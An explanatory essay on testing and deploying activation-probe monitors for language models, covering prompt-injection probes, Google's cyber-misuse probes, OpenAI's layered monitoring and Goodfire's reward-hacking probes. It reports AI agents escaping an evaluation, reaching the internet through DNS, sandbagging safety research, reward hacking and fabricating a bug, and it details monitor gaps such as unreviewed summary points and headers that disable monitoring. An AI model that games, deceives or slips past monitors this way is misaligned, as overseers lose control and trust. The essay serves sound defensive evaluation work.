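A conversation can change what a probe's score means while it is under way. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a "factuality" direction to Gemma-3-27B. They used yes-or-no questions, followed each with both possible answers, and summed the differences between the scores:

margin = Σ [score(question, true answer) − score(question, false answer)]

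A positive margin means the direction mostly rates true answers as more factual than false ones. When the researchers told the model it was opposite day and showed it two reversed answers, the margin turned negative. They then added opposite-day prompts to the training data to get a direction that such prompts would not reverse.

The sturdier direction still reversed during role-play. The researchers replayed one conversation about whether the model was conscious and another in which the model talked about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same on basic science questions but turned negative on questions about each conversation's subject. The model's answers changed as well, and its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to zero. A lie detector based on this direction would have rated false answers as factual.

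A test that used only general questions would have missed the reversal. The developer should therefore also ask questions about the conversation's subject at several points, and compare the scores with those for the same questions in an empty conversation.

Whether the probe is wrong in these cases depends on what it is meant to detect. If the model now represents a false claim as true, a lie detector could reasonably not flag it, but a detector of false statements that doesn't flag it has failed. Lampinen and colleagues think the model is adapting to a role rather than changing its beliefs. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the representation flipped back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories clearly labelled as fiction had much weaker effects. The evidence so far covers only a few conversations. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter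 version of Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, so a test on a small model could be falsely reassuring.

A conversation can also become harmful so gradually that no single message looks suspicious. *NeuroFilter* (2026) tracks both what the activation contains and how it changes from one turn to the next. To test for gradual harm, a developer has to label whole conversations, because each message would be labeled harmless on its own.

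### Building a hostile test set

The most severe test involves people who are trying to avoid detection. Developers can easily weaken this test by accident, because attacks often differ from harmless cases in ways unrelated to their purpose. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports this problem in the usual test for probes that detect malicious instructions in the emails and files an agent reads. The test compares the moments just after an agent reads an injected instruction with other moments in the same runs. A classifier given only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, with no access to the words or activations, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

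They built fairer comparisons by giving each attack several harmless counterparts. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injected text. A "look-alike" has the attack's formatting around a harmless notice. A third contains an ordinary instruction to a person, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. The table gives the median share, over six models, that probes flagged at their default threshold in applications the probes had seen in training.

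| Harmless case | Usual training data | With twins and look-alikes added |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% |
| Look-alike | 98% | 11% |
| Instruction to a person | 90% | 33% |

The two probes also used slightly different fitting procedures, but most of the improvement came from the data. A probe fitted with the second procedure on the usual data still flagged 59% of the twins and 95% of the look-alikes.

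In applications absent from training, the improved probe kept its low false-alarm rate but flagged only 58% of attacks stripped of their usual formatting, while the ordinary probe flagged 95%. A hostile test set therefore needs attacks without the familiar formatting and harmless cases with it. It needs the same mix for wording, because Karne's retrained guard flagged harmless indirect requests until its training data included some.

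The developer should next sort the attacks into families and keep whole families out of training, as in the leave-one-type-out test for kinds of deception. Kumar's split of the eight styles is a simple example.

A fixed list of attacks, however varied, doesn't test a monitor against someone who changes approach after being blocked. Kale and Vishwanath say that they did not study attackers who adapt, and *Latent Undertow* did not adapt its typing errors to the probe. Deliberate optimisation has defeated activation monitors in research settings. At least some testers should therefore be free to revise their attempts after seeing what the monitor does, and they should not be people whose earlier attempts the developer used to improve the monitor.

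These testers need a fixed query budget, the number of attempts they may make at each goal. If a monitor catches 95% of attempts and they are independent, an attacker with twenty tries has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, and attackers who learn from each attempt should do better. A recall figure for adaptive attacks therefore means little without the budget. The developer should also state what the testers saw after each attempt, such as the monitor's score or only whether the request went through, and test rival monitors under the same conditions.

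An attack should count as successful only if it gets past the monitor and the model then does what the attacker wanted, because heavy rewording can make a request unrecognizable to both the monitor and the model. Heavy rewording can also weaken the model's refusals. When David and colleagues added typos to malicious requests, the model switched from refusing to complying in 15 of 294 cases, mostly when every second word had a typo.

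Evaluations should report results for the worst prompt family as well as the average, because an attacker can choose which family to use. Minerva-7B gave wrong answers to 23% of the false claims overall, but to 72% when the question took the claim for granted. *Latent Undertow* found even larger differences between unfamiliar datasets. Across all of them, five probe designs classified between 77.5% and 82.1% of messages correctly at a fixed threshold, but every design flagged more than 97% of the cases in one dataset of harmless conversations involving tools, so an operator whose customers use tools this way would have to switch the monitor off.

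The worst result among several families of attacks is the one most likely to be a fluke. Suppose a monitor has a true recall of 90% on each of ten families, and the developer tests 20 attacks from each. There is a 36% chance that measured recall will be 75% or lower for at least one family. With 200 attacks per family, this would almost never happen. If the developer can't test that many from every family, a second, larger sample from the worst one would show whether the weakness is real.

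## How readouts are used in working safety systems

A monitor that passes these tests becomes one part of a larger system. Ordinary software must send it every request, other models check its alarms, and people respond to some of them. Any of these can fail even when the readout works perfectly. Google has published error rates for probes built for such a system, while OpenAI has mostly published the design of its own system and accounts of incidents.

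### Google's probes for cyber misuse

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes the user's input, and do not use its answer. The findings informed misuse probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in public versions of Gemini.

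Cyber misuse is hard to detect because harmful requests look like useful ones. A student might ask how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach, and a programmer might want help finding vulnerabilities in their own code.

The main technical problem was prompt length. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, but the researchers wanted to train on short ones because the activations from a full set of very long prompts don't fit in the training chips' memory. Moving the data in and out made training 22 times as expensive.

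A probe scores each token, then pools the scores into one for the whole prompt. Averaging works on short prompts but fails on long ones. Suppose a harmful request has 200 tokens that score 5 each, all other tokens score −1, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is (1,000 − 800) / 1,000 = 0.2, so the probe flags the request. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.999, so the probe misses it.

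An attention probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, but enough harmless text can still outweigh them. If each token of a harmful request gets 100 times the usual weight, the request can have 96% of the total weight in a short prompt but only 2% in a long one.

Using the highest score instead of an average avoids this dilution. One new design, MultiMax, finds the highest value of each of several learned scores and adds them up. The drawback is that a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has 900,000 chances to produce a high score. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work is a compromise. It takes an attention-weighted average inside every window of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest:

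score = max over *t* of [Σ α(*j*) *v*(*j*) / Σ α(*j*)]

Here *v*(*j*) is the score of token *j*, α(*j*) is its attention weight, and the sums run over the ten tokens ending at position *t*. Harmless text outside the window can't dilute the window's score, and one odd token inside it usually has less effect than it would if the score were a simple maximum.

The table gives error rates on test data. The training data included multi-turn conversations but no red-team attacks, and only one of the probes was trained on long prompts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed the moving-average probe in 2025. It combines each token's score with a running average of the earlier scores, gives equal weight to both, and keeps the highest result.

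| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Red-team attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 8.2% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 75.4% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.3% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
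| Rolling-window probe (selected) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 11.5% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe, long training | 1.2% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

On long prompts, the rolling-window probe did nearly as well as the attention probe trained on such prompts, and it took less compute to train. The ordinary attention probe missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts and flagged almost no harmless prompts, although Kramár and colleagues write that it raises too many alarms there.

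The multi-turn attacks begin innocently and become malicious over several messages. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of them, about twice as many as Flash. The moving-average probe missed only 5%, but it flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security, compared with 11.5% for the rolling-window probe. The published percentages suggest that there were 61 harmless conversations, so these false-positive rates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the 11.5% rate runs from about 5% to 22%.

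For the red-team data, Gemini 2.5 Pro hid each attack inside a story, and a grading model checked that the response was still harmful. Kramár and colleagues call this adaptive red teaming, but the final version makes only one attempt per attack, because an earlier version that revised its attempts after feedback was not significantly better. The selected probe's 42% miss rate therefore applies to single attempts, not to an attacker who keeps trying. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

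To compare classifiers overall, they used a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The rolling-window probe scored 2.6%, the averaging linear probe 6.2% and Flash 2.0%. A variant of the rolling-window probe scored 2.5%, which beats only the smallest language model, Flash Lite, at 3.7%, although they state that the variant outperforms all the language models. The weights suit a company that serves mostly harmless requests, but they make it easy to overlook how many disguised attacks a probe with a 2.6% error lets through.

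Combining the probe with a language model in a cascade gave better results than using either alone. The system passes requests that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to a prompted Gemini model. With Flash as the second stage, a cascade that sent it 8% of requests had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone. One such cascade beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the inference cost.

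The saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy, because the confidence intervals overlap at most settings and the researchers compared the settings on the test data. The error rates all come from prepared test sets, so they don't show what share of real attacks the deployed probes catch.

### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI uses probes to watch its own agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a monitoring system with four layers, followed by a human response. The first layers use little computing power per case and the later ones use more.

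| Layer | What reviews the case | What it looks at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | The model's activations |
| 1 | A language model | The agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use |
| 2 | Security and alignment investigators, which are AI agents | The agent's full history, plus any code they run to check it |
| 3 | An automated investigation, for sensitive work | Network logs and other system records |

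OpenAI set the probes to catch as many cases as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. Diario TI, in *OpenAI* (2026), reports that the company is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. For this reason, OpenAI also sends a random 5% of unflagged traffic to the language model in layer 1.

OpenAI sends reinforcement learning runs on its frontier models and employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, straight to layer 1 without screening them with the probes first. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* gives the reason as "the sensitivity of the probes", which could mean that they flag too much of this traffic to be useful as a filter. The language model reviews this traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space in its context.

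Most of the evidence for the whole system comes from two incidents. In July, agents running an internal research model escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on that evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how the company paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, partly to extend its monitoring.

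OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour through the new system. In the replay, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI did this reconstruction itself and already knew about the attack, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check.

The September incident is better evidence because the monitors were running at the time. During a training run, a model used DNS queries, which normally look up internet addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it improved containment.

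Neither Diario TI nor NDTV Profit reports which layer raised the alert in either case. If the September run counted as frontier reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was already exempting such runs from the probes, the probes did not help catch it. Both incidents therefore support the layered system but are not evidence that activation probes work.

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but Diario TI found no detection rates in OpenAI's account. The company reported that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna. Part of that advantage came from a prompt that OpenAI optimised for Sol.

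In the only outside test that Diario TI describes, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, spent three weeks in July and August attacking the system as it stood before the expansion. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic the system should have covered may have gone unreviewed between May and July, because it did not check the points at which agents summarised their context. An agent could also delay review indefinitely if it kept acting without returning control to the user, and a client could use two request headers to switch off monitoring for new agents. A more accurate readout would not have fixed any of these problems. OpenAI says it has corrected most of them.

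The probes may become more important if agents write down less of their reasoning, because the later layers rely heavily on text. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's warning that further declines in monitorability could soon leave the company with "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that findings from its own researchers' work may not hold elsewhere.

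OpenAI leaves a model's reward unchanged when its behaviour in training triggers a monitor, because a model that lost reward for revealing misconduct might learn to hide it. The reviews run alongside training without delaying it, so the system mostly limits damage after an agent has acted, although some critical alerts pause the work automatically.

Coverage has continued to grow. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the company monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. The monitoring for customers' agents can pause a conversation but doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's reviewers.

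### Audits and live monitoring at Anthropic

*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a round-up of research, reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed cascades that begin with a probe. This is second-hand evidence that Anthropic uses probes on live traffic, and it doesn't show how many attacks the probes catch.

The better-documented use is in audits before release, such as the J-lens cases where "fake" and "panic" appeared while Claude was fabricating a bug. Investigators choose a transcript that already looks odd and can spend hours on it. The readout only has to suggest an explanation they can test with a patch, and a misleading word wastes some of their time.

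A live monitor has to score every request within milliseconds, and its threshold has to work without anyone interpreting the result. Doing well in audits is therefore little evidence that a readout would do well on live traffic. Audits also cover only the situations that auditors thought to create.

Audits can still supply test cases for a live monitor. OpenAI uses auditor agents that vary tasks and environments until a model misbehaves, then checks whether its safeguards would detect and contain the behaviour. The same approach would work for a probe, as long as the developer kept some of the audit cases out of the probe's training data.

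### Goodfire's reward-hacking probes

Goodfire is developing probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a shortcut, such as finding the answer key. Its paper *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) claims that the probes catch cases that language models reading the chain of thought miss, and that they generalise well beyond their training data. The paper proposes using the probes to pause training runs and to find tasks that encourage cheating. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and these are its claims about its own method.

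The readout starts from a direction in activation space, the average difference between activations in simple synthetic coding examples. To see what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage describes computers built to do well on a speed test, and another describes a program that hid information to cheat at its task. Both passages are about gaming a measure, but neither is an example of a model doing so. The direction could therefore respond to the topic of gaming a measure, just as the probes tested by Fomin and colleagues responded to topic.

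Goodfire also reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three open models on three benchmarks. When cheating is this common, a high share of correct alarms would be poor evidence that the probe works where cheating is rare. A buyer would need to know what share of cheating runs the probe flags at a fixed false-positive rate, with that rate measured on honest runs of the same tasks.

How the target behaviour is defined also matters. Goodfire's description of reward hacking in practice includes models recognising that they are being evaluated, reasoning about hidden tests and copying solutions from memory. A model can recognise a test and still solve it honestly, so an operator who wants to stop cheating would need to know whether an alarm on such a run counts as correct.

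### What a cascade loses

In a cascade, the later stages see only the cases that the first stage sends them. If *r*₁ is the probe's recall, *q* is the share of unflagged traffic that the operator also sends on at random, and *r*₂ is the share of harmful cases that the later stages recognise when they see them, then

overall recall = [*r*₁ + *q*(1 − *r*₁)] × *r*₂

Suppose an operator handles a million agent sessions a day, 100 of them harmful. Its probe flags 90% of the harmful sessions and 5% of the harmless ones. The operator also sends 5% of unflagged sessions to the next stage, as OpenAI does.

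| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The probe flags it | 90 | 49,995 |
| The random sample picks it up | 0.5 | 47,495 |
| Nobody reviews it | 9.5 | 902,410 |

If the later stages detect 95% of the harmful sessions that reach them, the system catches 0.95 × 90.5, or about 86 a day. Without random sampling, it would catch 85.5. Sampling nearly doubles the number of reviews, from about 50,000 to 97,600, and catches one more harmful session roughly every two days.

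Random sampling is mainly useful for revealing that the probe has a blind spot. Suppose all 100 harmful sessions in a day are of a new kind that the probe never flags. Each has a 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% chance of being both sampled and recognised, so the chance of finding at least one is over 99%. But if only one session is harmful, the system has a 4.75% chance of catching it, so random sampling is a poor defence against a single disastrous failure.

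The chance of catching a harmful session also depends on whether the operator samples whole sessions or parts of them. It stays at 4.75% if the operator samples only whole sessions, but rises to 62% if the session has 20 parts, each sampled separately, and a reviewer could recognise the harm from any of them.

Random sampling doesn't help with behaviour that the later stages can't recognise either. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra was quietly doing poor work on safety research, and that the company's misalignment monitors had not flagged this in most of the sessions where researchers noticed it. An operator who used such monitors to check the random sample would count the unflagged sessions as harmless and underestimate how much the probe missed. Some of the sample should therefore go to people, or to a check that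 uses different evidence.

Each additional stage can lose harmful cases. If three later stages each forward 95% of the harmful cases they receive, only 86% get through all three. Gaps in coverage also lose cases. If 10% of traffic never reaches the monitor, as METR and Redwood Research thought possible for OpenAI's Codex traffic, the 86 daily catches in the example fall to about 77.

Operators accept these losses to save computing power. Kramár and colleagues estimate that using a second, comparably capable model to check every interaction could double serving costs. The cascade in the example sends fewer than 10% of sessions to the second model.

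### A trial in shadow mode

Before relying on a monitor, an operator can run it in shadow mode, where it scores live traffic but its alarms don't block or pause anything. This measures how often the monitor raises false alarms on the traffic it will handle. OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident tested whether the system would raise an alarm during a real attack, but replaying one attack can't show how many harmless evaluations would also raise one.

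1. Freeze the readout, the threshold and the written claim about what the monitor catches.
2. Run the monitor on all the traffic it is meant to cover, alongside the existing safeguards, for long enough to include weekends and busy periods.
3. Have reviewers label a random sample of flagged sessions and a random sample of unflagged ones without seeing the scores. If they find real harm, they should respond to it as usual.
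4. Insert known harmful cases from contained tests, including kinds absent from the training data.
5. Run the best text monitor on the same sessions and count what each one catches that the other misses.
6. Record how long alarms take to arrive and what share of sessions received a score at all.

The fourth step is necessary because random review can't measure recall when harm is rare. If reviewers find nothing harmful in 3,000 unflagged sessions, the 95% upper limit on the rate of missed cases is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. In the example, that limit would allow for about 950 missed cases a day, when the true number is ten. Lowering the limit to ten per million would take about 300,000 reviews that find no harmful cases.

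A capable agent may notice that an inserted case is a test. OpenAI has found that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal a test, even when the task comes from real use. An operator should therefore report recall on inserted cases separately, not as recall on live traffic.

### Checking for drift

After launch, a monitor's scores can shift because the model has changed or because its users have. To tell which, the operator can run the same few hundred prompts through the system every day. Scores on these prompts should stay almost constant if the model, the monitor and the software around them are unchanged. A jump points to a technical change, such as a new checkpoint that has moved the direction the probe reads. If the fixed prompts score as before but scores on live traffic shift, the traffic has probably changed.

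The share of sessions the monitor flags is also worth tracking, but it varies by chance. If a monitor flags 5% of 100,000 sessions a day and the alarms are independent, the daily count would average 5,000 with a standard deviation of about 69. Real alarms cluster because one customer can run the same job thousands of times, so the shadow trial is a better guide to normal variation. A fall in alarms deserves as much attention as a rise, since it could mean attackers have learned to avoid the monitor.

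The operator should also compare the number of sessions served with the number scored. This comparison could have shown that Codex traffic was going unreviewed, provided it included the points at which agents summarised their context. The number served needs to come from the system that runs the agents, because the monitor has no record of sessions it never received.

### How many alarms people can handle

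Suppose the automated stages in the earlier example send 1% of the harmless sessions they review to human reviewers. The reviewers would then receive about 975 false alarms and 86 real ones a day. If each alarm takes 15 minutes, one reviewer can handle 32 in an eight-hour day, so the operator needs 34 reviewers. With only ten, the backlog grows by about 740 cases a day, and a real alarm may wait behind hundreds of false ones.

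The same problem makes it hard to search old records. Goodfire notes that Anthropic's recent investigation of cybersecurity incidents involved 481 million transcripts. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 4.8 million harmless ones. Checking them at 30 seconds each would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person.

False alarms already limit how OpenAI responds to alerts. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can wake someone at any hour. Alerts from other traffic reach people during working hours, and OpenAI has switched off alerts for internal Codex use. The Hugging Face agents escaped from an evaluation, so their alerts would seem to fall into the working-hours group. An alert at 6 pm on a Friday could then wait 63 hours, until 9 am on Monday, which is much longer than the head start of about 30 hours in the replay.

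OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's work if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would limit the damage when no one is available, but it would also stop legitimate work whenever a false critical alert went unanswered. An operator should therefore use the shadow trial to count how many such pauses the monitor would have caused.

### Deciding in advance when to withdraw a monitor

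Before launching a monitor, the operator should write the rule for withdrawing it and give someone outside the team that built it the authority to apply that rule. A team that has spent months building a monitor can usually find a reason to delay withdrawing it. Reasonable triggers for withdrawal include a drop in recall on inserted cases, a false-alarm rate that reviewers can't keep up with, missing coverage, and an unexplained change in the monitor's scores on the fixed prompts.

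Suppose the claim requires 80% recall, and each week the operator inserts 50 fresh harmful cases. The operator stops relying on the monitor if it catches fewer than 40. If its true recall falls to 60%, this rule will almost certainly detect the drop in the first week. If recall falls only to 75%, the rule has about a 74% chance of detecting the drop each week.

The rule will also sometimes remove a good monitor. A monitor with a true recall of 90% has just under a 1% chance of catching fewer than 40 cases in any given week, but about a 39% chance of doing so at least once in a year. A failed week should therefore trigger the fallback at once, followed by a larger test of perhaps 200 cases to decide whether to withdraw the monitor permanently. Meanwhile, the monitor can return to shadow mode, so its developers can work out what went wrong without anyone depending on it.

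The fallback needs as much planning as the trigger. The most direct option is to send everything to the second stage, as OpenAI already does for frontier training and internal Codex traffic. In the example, this would increase the language model's load from 97,600 sessions a day to a million. An operator without that much spare capacity would have to pause some of the agents' work, and should decide before launch which work to pause first.
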